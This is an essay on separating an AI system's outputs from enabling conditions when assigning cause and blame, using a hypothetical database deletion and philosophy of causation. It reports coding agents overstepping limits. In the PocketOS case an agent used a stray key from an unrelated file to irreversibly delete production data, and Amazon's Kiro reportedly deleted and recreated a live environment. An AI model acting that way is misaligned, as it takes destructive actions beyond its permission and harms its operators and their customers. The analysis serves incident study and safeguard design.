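# Attributing effects to an AI system's outputs or to the infrastructure that enables them

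## An AI system, its outputs and the conditions it runs on

An event involving an AI system depends partly on what the system produced and partly on the conditions it ran under. For example, a language model can write a command that deletes a file, but whether the file is lost depends on the software that runs the command, the account it uses and any copies elsewhere. Attribution means separating these contributions. Engineers need to do this to choose a repair, and courts and regulators need to do it to decide who is liable. Achievements raise the same problem, such as when a laboratory credits a discovery to a model that had expert guidance and a large computing budget.

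### The deleted database

Suppose a company uses a coding agent, a language model with tools for carrying out programming tasks. An employee asks the agent to free disk space on a server. The agent issues a command that deletes a large storage volume, which turns out to hold customer data. The agent's credential, the digital key that accompanies its commands, permits deletion. Nobody made a backup, so the data are permanently lost.

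Let D stand for the delete command, P for the credential's permission to delete, N for the absence of a backup and L for the permanent loss. Then

L = D ∧ P ∧ N

where ∧ means "and". Each of D, P and N is either true or false, which gives eight combinations, and L is true in exactly one of them. With a read-only credential, the delete command produces an error message. With a backup, it produces an awkward afternoon. The broad credential and the missing backup, without a delete command, produce nothing at all, possibly for years.

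"The AI deleted the data" and "a bad credential lost the data" are both true descriptions of this case. The first names D and the second names P, and the two are compatible, but they suggest different repairs. Someone who focuses on the agent's command will want a better model or clearer instructions, while someone who focuses on the credential will want a narrower one, which would protect the data just as well from a faulty script or an employee's mistake. A better model makes a rash deletion less likely on every server where the agent works, whereas a narrower credential rules it out on one server, whatever the agent outputs. A backup would not prevent the command or the deletion, but it would allow the data to be recovered.

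Something similar happened in April 2026 to PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing* gives the account of the company's founder, Jer Crane. A coding agent, made up of the programming tool Cursor and Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task when it ran into a credential mismatch. It found another key in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the database. Crane blamed both the agent and the key, which he had created to manage web domains. He said that nothing had warned him it could delete production data.

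Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, gave Railway's account. The request carried a valid key, so Railway's programming interface ran it immediately and with no way to undo it, as it would have run the same request from an automated script. The same deletion through Railway's dashboard had a 48-hour grace period. Railway also kept disaster backups at another site, and it recovered the data, although more than 30 hours after the deletion Crane still had not been told whether recovery was possible. In the letters above, D and P held but N did not, so L did not follow. Without changing the model, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to deletions through the programming interface, as it announced in *Undoable volume deletes* (2026).

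### From prompt to effect

In the invented case, several pieces of software lie between the sentence an employee types and the disappearance of a volume. The central one is the model, the trained network with its architecture and weights. The harness, also called scaffolding, runs the model in a loop, manages its context (the text the model receives) and passes the model's requests to tools. Anthropic makes the same distinction in the glossary for its coding agent, where Claude Code is the harness and Claude is the model inside it.

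In its older uses, "harness" refers to the scripts that software testers use to run a program and the suites that AI researchers use to grade models. *What makes a harness a harness* (Macedo, 2026) distinguishes the agent harness by four conditions that must all hold while a task is running: a loop of reasoning, action and observation; an interface to tools; active management of the model's context; and at least one control that works even if the model does not follow instructions. The model needs the tools to alter anything outside its own text, and only the control contains it or checks its reports of success.

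The employee's request passes through these steps:

1. The employee types the request.
2. The harness adds standing instructions, a list of available tools and any earlier conversation, and sends the whole to the model.
3. The model emits a tool request, which names a tool (here the shell, the program that executes typed commands) and supplies the delete command as its argument.
4. The harness checks the tool request against its permission settings.
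5. The shell runs the command, and the server checks the credential.
6. The volume disappears, and the harness returns the result to the model, which continues or stops.

The direct output ends with step 3, and everything up to that point is text. *How tool use works*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation, says that the model "never runs anything on its own". The model produces a block with a tool's name and a set of arguments, and the customer's application extracts them, performs the operation and sends back the result. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, documents the same division of labour for the models on its Bedrock service. For some tools, such as web search, the provider's own servers perform the operation, and several rounds can pass before the customer's application receives anything. The direct output ends in the same place whether the customer's computer or the provider's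 acts on it. In an ordinary chat, a person may act on the output instead. If the employee had asked for advice and pasted the delete command into a terminal, the command could have been identical.

Safeguards work at different steps along this path and are easy to confuse. A written instruction such as "never delete production data" enters at step 2 and changes what the model is likely to emit, but it cannot stop a request that the model has already emitted. A permission rule works at step 4. In Claude Code, as Anthropic describes it, the harness checks the rules that deny an action, then those that require it to ask the user, then those that allow it, and applies the first match. A sandbox works at step 5 and limits which files and network addresses a running command can reach. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) classes the instruction as a preference, the rule as a control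 and the sandbox as a boundary that the operating system enforces. In the PocketOS case, according to text that the agent produced afterwards, its standing instructions prohibited destructive and irreversible commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code, unless the user asked for them. The deletion went through Railway's interface, not git.

Permission can be technical or formal. At PocketOS, the key gave technical permission to delete the volume, since Railway's interface accepted it. But nobody had given formal permission. Crane had not asked for a deletion and had made the key for another purpose. In the invented case, P refers to technical permission because that determines whether the command takes effect.

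The harness acts both before and after the end of step 3. The instructions and tool descriptions it gives the model help produce the request. The checks it runs afterwards act on a request that already exists, so for attribution they count as conditions. The loop also complicates attribution, because after step 6 the result of the command enters the model's context and the next output depends on it. The effects of earlier outputs can therefore be among the causes of later ones. For example, a misleading error message in the tenth round can help produce a destructive command in the eleventh.

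Whether an effect can be reversed is a separate question. Claude Code saves a snapshot of each file before editing it, so that a user can restore the earlier version. According to Anthropic, restoring a snapshot does not undo changes a shell command made to a file, unless the agent had already used its editing tools on that file in the same conversation. A user who relied on these snapshots as a backup could be in situation N without knowing it.

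### Capabilities, affordances and propensities

The path shows where the output ends, but describing what a system could have done or tends to do requires other terms. *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, by Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, develops a vocabulary for this. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation in London, first published the paper in November 2023 for auditors concerned with catastrophic risk. It traces the effects of AI back through a chain that extends to training and governance.

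They first distinguish the model from the AI system, which consists of the model and other parts that shape its abilities. These parts are certain prompts and any retrieval database, a store of documents the system can draw on while it works. For example, a model with no skill in computer attacks may show some when its system prompt contains the manual for an attack program. Adding the manual changes the system without changing the model's weights.

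A behaviour is an action or output that the system produces, together with the context in which it occurs. In the invented case, the behaviour is the delete command, issued in response to a request for disk space. An affordance is a resource or opportunity the system has for affecting the world, such as internet access or a working credential.

Sharkey and colleagues then divide capabilities by how much they take for granted about affordances:

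- Absolute capabilities are all the behaviours that a system could exhibit given any hypothetical set of affordances. A chatbot in cold storage, with no computer running it, keeps the absolute capability to chat.
- Contextual capabilities are the behaviours that the system could exhibit right now, with the affordances it has. A system that knows how to browse the web but has no internet connection is not contextually capable of browsing.
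- Reachable capabilities include the contextual ones and add whatever the system could do after obtaining further affordances from where it stands. The example in the paper is GPT-4, an OpenAI model of 2023: it might fail to add two six-digit numbers, but with a web browser it could find an online calculator and get the sum right.

Giving a system more affordances enlarges the other two sets without changing its absolute capabilities, so a change of credential can matter as much as a change of model. The PocketOS deletion fits the idea of a reachable capability well. The agent apparently could not delete the volume with the keys meant for its task, but it could read files on the machine, and one of them held a stronger key that let it do so. Anyone who had listed only the tools and keys that Crane meant the agent to use would have missed this capability.

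A propensity is a tendency to express one behaviour rather than another that the system could also express. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of GPT-3.5, an earlier OpenAI model, which usually refused requests for harmful content. Users could get it to produce such content with specially crafted prompts, so it had the capability, and its refusals reflected a propensity. A single instance is enough to show that a system has a capability. To establish a propensity, testers need a representative sample of settings, which Sharkey and colleagues expect to be much harder because there are so many possible settings. In the invented case, the deletion proves that the agent could emit the command, but it is weak evidence of how often the agent would do so if a thousand employees asked for disk space.

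The boundary between an AI system and its affordances is open to dispute. Sharkey and colleagues place a scaffold's prompts inside the system, because prompts shape what it can do, but they count the scaffolding program itself as an affordance, along with plugins and interfaces. A wider definition includes the whole harness in the system. From here on, "AI system" has this wider meaning, which suits the study of incidents because users receive and configure the model and harness as one product. The choice of definition can affect attribution. Suppose the agent's harness normally asks for confirmation before any deletion, and an update removes this step. Under the wider definition the update has changed the AI system, which makes "the AI system caused the loss" easier to defend than under the narrow definition, where the same system has only gained an affordance. The model is the same in either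 case.

Some of these terms have since entered official use. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks providers to examine a model's propensities and affordances as sources of risk, as well as its capabilities.

### But-for causes and baselines

A but-for cause is a factor without which the effect would not have occurred. In the invented case, D, P and N are all but-for causes of L. The data would have survived if the agent had not issued the delete command or if the credential had not allowed deletion, and the company would have restored the data if a backup had existed. This is why both descriptions of the accident were true.

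The word "without" hides a choice. To take a factor away is to put something else in its place, and the answer can depend on what that is. The baseline is this alternative situation, the one with which the actual situation is compared. Each factor in the invented case passes the test against one reasonable baseline and fails it against another:

| Factor | Baseline | Result under the baseline | But-for cause? |
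|---|---|---|---|
| D | The agent deletes only temporary files | The data survive | Yes |
| D | A hurried engineer does the job and deletes the same volume | The data are gone | No |
| P | The credential allows deletion of temporary files only | The command fails | Yes |
| P | The agent has a second, equally broad key within reach | The data are gone | No |
| N | A backup exists at another site | The company restores the data | Yes |
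| N | A backup exists on the same volume | The data and the backup are gone | No |

Measured against the baseline of the hurried engineer, the agent's command made no difference to the outcome, since a person in the same position would have done the same damage. This comparison tests whether using an agent instead of an engineer made things worse, not whether the agent's command contributed to the actual loss. Both questions are reasonable, and two parties who dispute whether "the AI" caused a loss may be using different baselines.

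Backups raise a similar difficulty. Crane complained that Railway kept its ordinary backups on the volume they were meant to protect. Abdelwahab replied that the backups had only seemed unavailable in the interface, and that the off-site copies existed regardless. A useful baseline therefore has to specify where the backup was and whether the same command could remove it, not just that there was one.

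What counts as a cause also depends on how the effect is described. L is a permanent loss. If the company instead asks why its service went down for a day, the absence of a backup may no longer count as a cause, because restoring from a backup can also take a day. A statement that some factor "made the difference" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies both a baseline and a definite effect.

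### Three questions about one event

People who explain a failure often treat three questions as one: what caused it, how much each factor contributed, and who is accountable for it. The questions require different kinds of evidence, and answering one rarely settles the others.

An investigator can establish the cause of the invented loss by checking the logs, credential settings and storage records, then applying the but-for test with a stated baseline. This does not show what percentage of the loss each factor caused. Removing any one of D, P and N would avert the whole loss, so each could be assigned 100 per cent of it, for a total of 300 per cent. Putting a figure on the agent's contribution requires something more, such as the rate at which agents and engineers with the same task issue a delete command, or a rule for dividing a joint effect. Who must answer for the loss depends on duties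 and expectations as well as causes. The employee who typed the request is also a but-for cause, since there would have been no command without it, yet few people would blame someone for wanting disk space. N is a missing backup. Nobody made it, so only a norm about whose job it was can identify the person who should have.

An outage at Amazon in December 2025 shows how hard it can be to separate the effects of an AI system's outputs from those of the conditions it runs on. The Decoder's article *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarised a Financial Times report based on four people familiar with the matter. Engineers had reportedly let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make changes, the agent opted to delete and recreate the environment it was working in, and customers lost a service for 13 hours. Amazon replied that the interruption, which affected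 a tool for tracking cloud costs, was caused by "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI".

The two accounts are closer than they sound, because the newspaper named the equivalent of D, Amazon named the equivalent of P, and Amazon did not deny in its statement that the agent made the change. "Misconfigured access controls" is a plausible claim about cause, since the engineer had broader permissions than expected, while "user error" is a claim about fault. "Not AI" is harder to support. Amazon argued that the same issue could occur with any developer tool or with manual action. Under the but-for test, however, it would need to show that an engineer or an ordinary script doing that job would also have deleted the environment, not just that this could have happened. Amazon added that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but error rates across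 many uses do not establish what happened in December.

Amazon afterwards made peer review mandatory for access to production systems. In The Decoder's view, the timing was hard to square with the explanation of user error. The new requirement is weak evidence about the cause either way, because a second reviewer can stop a bad change whether a person or an agent proposes it. It is more relevant to who should be held responsible. According to the Financial Times, the agents had the same permissions as their operators and the engineers didn't need anyone else's approval, and an organisation sets those arrangements, not an individual user.

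In that case Amazon had built the agent, employed the engineer and set the access rules, so it was responsible to outsiders for all of it. At PocketOS these roles were divided among separate parties. Anthropic had trained the model, Cursor had built the harness, Railway had designed the key and the deletion procedure, and Crane had left the key in a file on the machine.

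## Causes and enabling conditions

Under the but-for test, the delete command, the credential and the missing backup all count as causes of the data loss, because the loss required all three. Yet people tend to call one such factor the cause and the others conditions. Philosophers call this causal selection, and they disagree about whether it reflects a real difference between the factors or only the speaker's interests.

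The usual example is lighting a match. Let S stand for the strike, O for the presence of oxygen and F for the flame. Then F = S ∧ O, which has the same form as L = D ∧ P ∧ N, the equation for the deleted database. The flame needs both the strike and the oxygen, yet almost everyone would say that the strike caused it and the oxygen was merely present.

### The parity argument

John Stuart Mill, the nineteenth-century English philosopher, saw no scientific basis for this distinction. In *A System of Logic* (1843) he wrote of the "capricious manner in which we select" one condition and call it the cause. His argument runs roughly as follows:

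1. An event depends on a very large number of factors, and if any one of them had been missing it would not have happened.
2. All these factors therefore stand in the same relation to the event. The flame needs the oxygen exactly as it needs the strike.
3. A distinction between the cause and the conditions would have to rest on a difference in that relation, and there is none.
4. People who single out one factor must therefore be relying on something else, such as what they want to know or what they assume their listeners know already.

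David Lewis, who developed an influential counterfactual theory of causation in the twentieth century, also held that all the factors behind an effect are equally its causes, a thesis known as Millean parity. He wrote that people may pick out the abnormal causes, those under human control, or just those they want to talk about, but that he had nothing to say about these "principles of invidious discrimination". He wanted a "broad and nondiscriminatory concept" of cause, and the but-for test is a simple version of one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2003) describes this dismissal of selection as the general view among philosophers.

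The first two steps are hard to fault in the case of the match. The philosopher C. J. Ducasse tried to separate the factors by defining a cause as a change sufficient for the event and a condition as something merely necessary for it, but a strike is not sufficient without oxygen. Most other critics dispute the third step. They accept that the factors are equally necessary and look for another difference between them, for example in what is normal or in the cases being compared.

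H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, two legal philosophers at Oxford, gave the main reason to study how people distinguish causes from background conditions. In *Causation in the Law* (1959), they pointed out that people draw this distinction in predictable ways. A lawyer, a historian and an ordinary person would all blame a house fire on a short circuit or a dropped cigarette, and none of them would blame the oxygen. Hart and Honoré also held that nobody thinks about causes without drawing this distinction. If they are right, it would already influence the intuitions about what caused what that philosophers use to test theories like Lewis's. That is a problem for Lewis, who wanted to leave the distinction out of his theory.

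The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because people who share the same interests would also agree. But it does show that people follow some kind of rules when they select causes. These rules don't limit speakers to one cause per event. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that when four movers carry a piano upstairs, each mover's effort counts as a cause and the staircase as a condition. So the delete command and the broad credential could both be causes of the lost data, even if something else, such as the electricity supply, is only a condition.

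### Normal and abnormal factors

Hart and Honoré proposed two contrasts for telling causes from conditions. Abnormal factors are causes, while conditions belong to the usual state or working of the thing in question. Free and deliberate human acts are also causes. What is normal depends on the setting: if a fire breaks out in a factory where staff keep oxygen away from part of the process, the oxygen can be the cause. In the invented case, a command that destroys customer data is abnormal and so counts as a cause, unless agents at that company issue such commands all the time. The second contrast is harder to apply. A model's output is not a human act, and the nearest deliberate acts are the employee's request and the administrator's choice of credential. (Courts have their own rules about intervening acts, which come up under the legal tests.)

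Critics commonly object that "abnormal" is vague, and the Stanford Encyclopedia says it may be so vague that the view differs from Mill's only in words. Later philosophers tried to be more exact. Peter Menzies distinguished a factor's default value, which it takes in the normal course of events, from its deviant values, and identified the cause as the factor that deviates. Christopher Hitchcock and Joshua Knobe held that statistical norms, moral norms and norms of proper function, meaning how a thing is supposed to work, can all set the default. Formal rankings of normality, which belong with the analysis of single events, build on the same idea.

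Separating the norms makes the proposal clearer and shows how they can conflict. Suppose nearly all of a company's credentials allow deletion, although its written rules forbid that permission. The credential is then statistically normal and the command unusual, but under the written rules the credential is the deviation. Frühstückl (2025), in *Interactive causes and causal selection*, adds that some fields have no agreed default. Ecologists, for instance, often cannot say what a normally functioning ecosystem would be. A company that has used coding agents for only a few months may likewise have no agreed default for how broad their credentials should be.

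*Causes versus enabling conditions*, by the psychologists Cheng and Novick (1991), raised further problems with using normality to identify enabling conditions. Suppose a man is wearing his wedding ring, as usual, when an explosion occurs in his flat. The ring and the oxygen in the room are equally normal, but only the oxygen contributed to the explosion, so normality alone does not distinguish a condition from an irrelevant fact. Common things can also be causes. Gravity is present everywhere on Earth, yet people readily say that it makes objects fall. Sunlight is also common, yet it causes some cases of skin cancer, which is rare.

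Normality does better with absences such as N, the missing backup. Suppose a gardener fails to water some flowers and they die. The chancellor did not water them either, and they would have lived if he had, so both omissions are causes by the but-for test. A normality theory excludes the chancellor because nobody expects him to water flowers. Similarly, only a norm about whose job it was to make the backup ties its absence to a particular person. *Kolja Ehrenstein's Causal Pluralism in the Life Sciences* (Baxter 2023) reviews a book that defends normality theories on these grounds. Baxter is wary of excluding far-fetched causes this way because scientists often change their minds about what is far-fetched. Expectations about safeguards change too. Now that Railway delays deletions through its programming interface by 48 hours, the lack of such a delay at another host looks more like a cause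 of a loss than it did before.

### The cases compared

The philosopher J. L. Mackie described more precisely what necessary factors have in common. Lightning, dry wood and oxygen might together be sufficient for a forest fire, but this set is not necessary, since a campfire could have replaced the lightning. Mackie called each member of such a set an INUS condition, an insufficient but necessary part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition.

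Data loss works in the same way. Let H stand for a hardware failure that destroys the volume. Then

L = (D ∧ P ∧ N) ∨ (H ∧ N)

where ∨ means "or". D and P are INUS conditions of permanent loss. N occurs in both sets, so on this equation no permanent loss can happen without it, and yet few people would name the missing backup as the cause ahead of the command. Mackie's condition therefore does not explain selection. Within any one set, as Cheng and Novick point out, every member still has the same logical relation to the effect.

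Mackie explained selection with the causal field, the range of cases that a question takes for granted. Asking what caused an explosion means asking what made the difference between this case and the cases in the field where nothing exploded. If the field is a block of flats in normal use, it already includes residents who strike matches to light cigarettes, so the gas leak is the cause. Nobody calls a person's birth the cause of their death, because the field contains only people who have been born. Mackie illustrated the field with examples like these but did not define it.

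Cheng and Novick turned the idea into a calculation. They call the set of events that the context implies the focal set. Within it, the contrast for a factor i is

ΔP = P(effect | i) − P(effect | not i)

where P(effect | i) is the proportion of cases with factor i in which the effect occurs. A factor with a noticeably large contrast is a candidate cause. If a factor is present in every case, there are no cases without it, and the second term has no value. Such a factor is an enabling condition if it makes a difference in some other focal set, and it is irrelevant if it makes no difference in any. For a forest fire, lightning has a contrast because it strikes on some days and not on others, whereas oxygen is there every day. The wedding ring has no effect in any set, so the calculation also separates conditions from irrelevant facts.

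They tested this in two experiments. The first compared it with an explanation close to Mill's, that people treat a factor as a mere condition because the listener already knows about it. Seventy-six students at the University of California, Los Angeles, read about Joan, whose garden flourished while some of her neighbours' plants withered. In one version Joan's mother asked why, and in the other an alien who knew very little about plants asked. When the students first answered in their own words, 66 per cent mentioned watering to the alien and 32 per cent to the mother. For sunlight, the figures were 26 and 5 per cent.

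The students then classified each factor as a cause, a mere condition or neither. The listener evidently affects which factors people mention, but it made almost no difference to these classifications. In both versions, 90 per cent called watering a cause. Only 18 per cent in the alien version and 21 per cent in the mother version called sunlight a cause, although every student believed that plants need it. Sunlight reached all the gardens equally.

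The second experiment, with 78 students, tested whether the calculation or normality better predicted what people call a cause. In one story, a farmer's five corn fields received the same water and sunlight but had different soil. In the other, dandelions grew in the sunny parts of a yard but not under its trees, though the soil and rain were the same throughout. Cheng and Novick also varied how common the decisive factor was, so that either four of the five fields had rich soil or only one did. About 90 per cent of students called nutrients a cause of the corn's growth, but 7 per cent called them a cause of the dandelions'. For sunlight, the figures were 12 per cent for the corn and 93 per cent for the dandelions. Whether the factor was common or rare made no discernible difference, and students judged the corn and the dandelions in the same way even though only the corn was wanted. These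 figures exclude the 11 to 17 per cent of students in each version who had a different comparison in mind, but including them did not change the pattern.

This is good evidence that the comparison matters more than rarity in simple cases. It is less informative about where the comparison comes from, because the stories already included it. The question about the corn, for example, was specifically why it grew in the recently cleared fields. In ordinary life, the speaker has to find a comparison. Quillien and Lucas (2023), in *Counterfactuals and the Logic of Causal Selection*, discuss a more recent psychological proposal that people pick out a cause by simulating other ways things could have happened.

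Kenneth Waters, a philosopher of biology, argued that once someone specifies an effect as a difference within a real population, there is an objective answer to which factors made that difference. He defined an actual difference maker as a factor whose variation in the population accounts, at least partly, for the variation in the effect. In a box of matches, some are struck and others are not, while oxygen surrounds them all, so striking rather than oxygen explains why only some of them light.

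Franklin-Hall, in *Explaining Causal Selection with Explanatory Causal Economy*, objects that the choice of population then determines which factor counts as the cause. For example, the cause of a fruit fly's red eyes is its gene if the fly is compared with purple-eyed flies that have a different variant, but may be temperature if the same fly is compared with genetically identical flies raised at other temperatures. She makes the same objection to every theory that adds a contrast, a field or a framework to the question. People also select causes without any obvious population in mind, as when they say that a brick broke a window, not that the absence of a wall in front of it did. Defenders can always reply that the speaker had some comparison in mind, but a theory that lets them supply whichever comparison gives the right answer is close to untestable.

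Her own proposal is that a good explanation is brief and cites factors that make the event robust, meaning that it would still have happened if other things had been somewhat different. On this measure, the brick belongs in the explanation because the window would probably have survived if nobody had thrown anything. The absence of a wall adds very little, since there would almost certainly have been no wall anyway. By the same reasoning, a rare delete command explains a loss better than a credential the agent would have had anyway. Applying the measure still requires deciding which other possibilities count as close to the actual one.

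The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a way to reconcile Mill with his critics that seems right. Speakers differ, sometimes unpredictably, over which alternatives they have in mind, but once those are fixed, they mostly agree about the cause. Mill's third step holds only as long as nobody specifies a comparison. Once someone does, the strike and the oxygen differ factually, because one varies across the cases and the other does not. Speakers' interests guide their choice of comparison, and the facts then determine which factor is the cause.

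### The reverse counterfactual

Alex Broadbent looked for a difference between causes and conditions that does not depend on a population. Lewis's analysis starts from the but-for relation, in which the effect would not have occurred without the cause. Broadbent (2007), in *A Reverse Counterfactual Analysis of Causation*, reverses this, so that the cause would not have occurred without the effect. He argues that this holds for causes but not for mere conditions. If there had been no flame, nobody would have struck the match, but there would still have been oxygen in the room.

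This reasoning is problematic because it runs backwards in time, from a change in a later event to a change in an earlier one. Philosophers call a conditional of this kind a backtracking counterfactual, and on Lewis's standard reading it is usually false. On that reading, the past stays as it was until just before the supposed change, so if the match had not lit, someone would still have struck it. The strike then fails the test along with the oxygen. Broadbent defends a reading that allows backtracking over two chapters of his thesis.

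Even with that reading, the verdict can shift, because it still seems to depend on assumptions about what is usual. At a company where destructive commands are rare, it is natural to say that if the data had survived, the agent would not have issued the command. At a company that nearly always makes backups, it is at least as natural to say that there would have been a backup. Broadbent offers the test as a necessary condition on causation and argues that no counterfactual condition could be sufficient, so the test can rule out a factor as a cause but cannot establish that it is one.

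### Enabling and modifying conditions

Frühstückl instead defines enabling factors in terms of interaction, in which the effect of one factor depends on the value of another. Suppose X is a direct cause of Y, and Z interacts with X. Z is an enabling factor for the relationship between X and Y if X contributes positively to Y at some values of Z but does not cause Y at others. For example, oxygen is an enabling factor for lighting a match, because striking the match produces a flame only when oxygen is present.

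Under this definition, Z enables another factor and need not produce the effect directly. Frühstückl's example is a drug that works only in patients with a certain gene variant. The variant enables the drug to work but does not cure anyone by itself. Similarly, a delete command has no effect without the right credential, though the credential itself deletes nothing.

A modifying factor changes the size or direction of an effect rather than determining whether it occurs. Suppose a fertilizer helps plants in slightly acidic soil but harms them in strongly acidic or strongly alkaline soil. The fertilizer affects plants in all these soils, and the acidity determines whether it helps or harms them.

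Frühstückl also expresses the two definitions as probabilities, where ¬ means "not":

Enabling: P(Y | X, Z) > P(Y) and P(Y | X, ¬Z) = P(Y)

Modifying: P(Y | X, Z) > P(Y) and P(Y | X, ¬Z) < P(Y)

These formulas do not quite match the verbal definitions. Without oxygen the chance of a flame is zero, which is lower than the overall chance P(Y), so oxygen would count as a modifying factor under the formulas. The comparison should keep Z fixed. For an enabling factor, P(Y | X, ¬Z) should equal P(Y | ¬X, ¬Z), meaning that without oxygen, striking the match makes no difference. The modifying formula also covers only reversals in the direction of an effect, whereas the verbal definition includes changes in its size.

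Frühstückl uses these definitions to distinguish causes, causal context and background conditions, instead of the usual two categories of cause and background. Modifying factors form the causal context, and an explanation has to include them as part of the cause. Enabling factors are background conditions, which an explanation may leave out even though the effect depends on them.

Frühstückl's main example is the spread of giant bamboo in Japan, from a study by Spake and colleagues. Shade from native trees affects whether bamboo can establish itself, but the effect depends on temperature. Dense shade protects bamboo from light damage in cold, bright places and holds it back in warmer ones. Thinning the trees would therefore tend to hinder bamboo where it is cold and help it where it is warm, so a forester who dismissed temperature as background could make the problem worse. Frühstückl treats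 sunlight, by contrast, as an enabling condition, because bamboo needs it for photosynthesis.

The database has modifying conditions as well. If the outcome of interest is whether the company's service keeps running, the effect of a delete command depends on what the volume contains. Deleting temporary files from a full volume may prevent an outage, whereas deleting customer data causes one. A backup can be relevant to both enabling and modifying conditions. A deletion leads to permanent loss of the whole volume only if there is no backup, and if there is one, its age affects how much recent work the company loses. Frühstückl accepts that one factor can both enable and modify. A fire needs a certain level of oxygen to burn at all, and more oxygen beyond that level makes it hotter.

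It is less clear whether this answers Mill. If there are only two factors, each either present or absent, the definition makes each an enabler of the other. Striking a match produces a flame only if there is oxygen, but oxygen contributes to a flame only if there is a strike or some other source of heat. Frühstückl replies that lightning or a magnifying glass could start a fire instead, and that oxygen enables all of these while none of them enables oxygen in the same general way. To the objection that hydrogen burns in chlorine without any oxygen, he answers that a factor has its role within a particular mechanism. But within the mechanism of a struck match, the strike is as indispensable as the oxygen. The asymmetry appears only across several ways of starting a fire, so it again depends on which cases are compared. He also appeals to chemistry, in which an oxidant and a source of heat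 do different jobs. That difference is real, but it does not by itself show which of them should be called the cause.

James Woodward, a philosopher of science, explained the asymmetry by how finely a factor controls the effect. People regard a radio's tuning dial as a more informative cause of what they hear than its on/off switch because the dial selects among many stations. A credential that either permits or forbids deletion is like the switch, while a command that names a particular storage volume to delete is like the dial. Frühstückl thinks the number of settings is irrelevant and that the switch is an enabling condition because the dial has no effect while the radio is off.

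In the invented case, P and N are both enabling conditions, so Frühstückl's rule would put them in the background of an explanation. They may still deserve attention first when the aim is to prevent accidents, because a narrower credential or a backup guards against many different triggers. Frühstückl suggests a similar use of the distinction in public policy, where policymakers would put enabling conditions in place or remove them, and adjust modifying conditions.

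### The deleted database in two firms

Two hypothetical firms illustrate how these tests give different results. Each runs 100 agents for a year without backups, and L = D ∧ P ∧ N holds for every agent. Each firm's written rules forbid credentials that allow deletion.

In the first firm, all 100 agents hold the same broad credential. Two of them issue a delete command against customer data, and both volumes are permanently lost. The contrast for D, the loss rate among agents that issue the command minus the rate among those that don't, is 2/2 − 0/98 = 1. The contrast for P is undefined because no agent lacks the credential, which leaves the command standing out as the cause.

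In the second firm, every agent issues such a command during the year, but only ten hold the broad credential, and ten volumes are lost. The contrast for P is 10/10 − 0/90 = 1, and this time D has no contrast. The credential stands out, although the equation connecting the three factors to the loss has not changed.

| Test | First firm | Second firm |
|---|---|---|
| But-for test | D, P and N equally | D, P and N equally |
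| Difference between agents in the firm | D | P |
| Statistical normality | D | P |
| The firm's rule on credentials | P | P |
| Reverse counterfactual, with backtracking | Probably D | Probably P |
| Frühstückl's roles | D, with P and N in the background | D, with P and N in the background |

The rule on credentials selects P even in the first firm, where all 100 agents breached it. The breach cannot explain why two agents lost data and 98 did not, but it explains why the firm was exposed to such a loss. Frühstückl's classification has the opposite weakness in the second firm, because it allows an explanation to leave out the only factor that separates the ten agents that lost data from the other 90. He might not insist on his classification in this case, since he thinks Menzies's defaults work adequately where there is a clear idea of what is normal, and a firm with written access rules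 has one.

Commands and credentials will both vary in many real firms. For this situation Cheng and Novick define an interaction contrast, which measures how much the effect of one factor changes when the other is present:

[P(L | D, P) − P(L | ¬D, P)] − [P(L | D, ¬P) − P(L | ¬D, ¬P)]

Without backups, this comes to (1 − 0) − (0 − 0) = 1. The cause is then the combination of a destructive command and a credential that permits it, and there is no reason to name only one of them.

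The parties to a dispute tend to make different comparisons. A company that has lost data will compare the day of the loss with earlier days, when the agent had the same credential but issued no such command, so it blames the agent. The agent's vendor will compare this customer with others that use the same model under narrower credentials and have lost nothing, so it blames the credential. Both can be right about their own comparison, but the vendor's can't reveal a fault in the model, because every customer's model has the same fault. However many losses the fault contributes to, it looks like a mere condition, as sunlight did among gardens that all received it. Finding such a fault requires a comparison in which the model varies, for example with a different model or a human engineer doing the same work under the same credential.

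## Kinds of enabling condition, and conditions the system creates

The equation for the lost database contains only the delete command, a credential and a missing backup. A fuller account would add the chips that ran the model, the data it learned from, the harness that passed on its request and the employee who gave the model the task. Some of these factors would appear in almost any event involving an AI system, while others are specific to this loss. An agent can also create conditions, for example by writing a script or obtaining a key, and these are hard to assign to either its output or its circumstances.

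### From determinants to conditions

Sharkey and colleagues list nine determinants of an AI system's behaviour, working backwards from the behaviour itself:

1. the affordances available to the system
2. its absolute capabilities and propensities
3. its mechanistic structure, meaning the algorithms it implements internally
4. learning, both in training and from material in its context
5. effective compute (the amount of computation multiplied by the efficiency of its use) and the content of the training data
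6. security
7. deployment design
8. training-experiment design
9. governance and institutions

The list mixes different kinds of things, so it has to be rearranged for attribution. Capabilities, propensities and mechanistic structure describe the system itself, and learning is how the system acquired them. Design and governance are human decisions that set the other items. The remaining items, affordances, compute, data and security, are conditions in the sense used here. Sharkey and colleagues say that affordances depend on how widely the system is distributed, what actuators, interfaces and scaffolding it has, whether it trains online (on data collected during training) and what guardrails limit it.

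Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), also at Apollo Research, separate intrinsic factors (capabilities and propensities) from extrinsic ones (deployment context, affordances and permissions). They treat permissions as a separate category. Combining the two schemes gives eight kinds of condition, ordered roughly from training to physical effects.

For each kind of condition, it matters who controls it and whether anything could replace it. If a substitute was available, the condition fails the but-for test against a baseline that includes the substitute, as the credential did when the agent had access to a second key.

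### Conditions that shape the output

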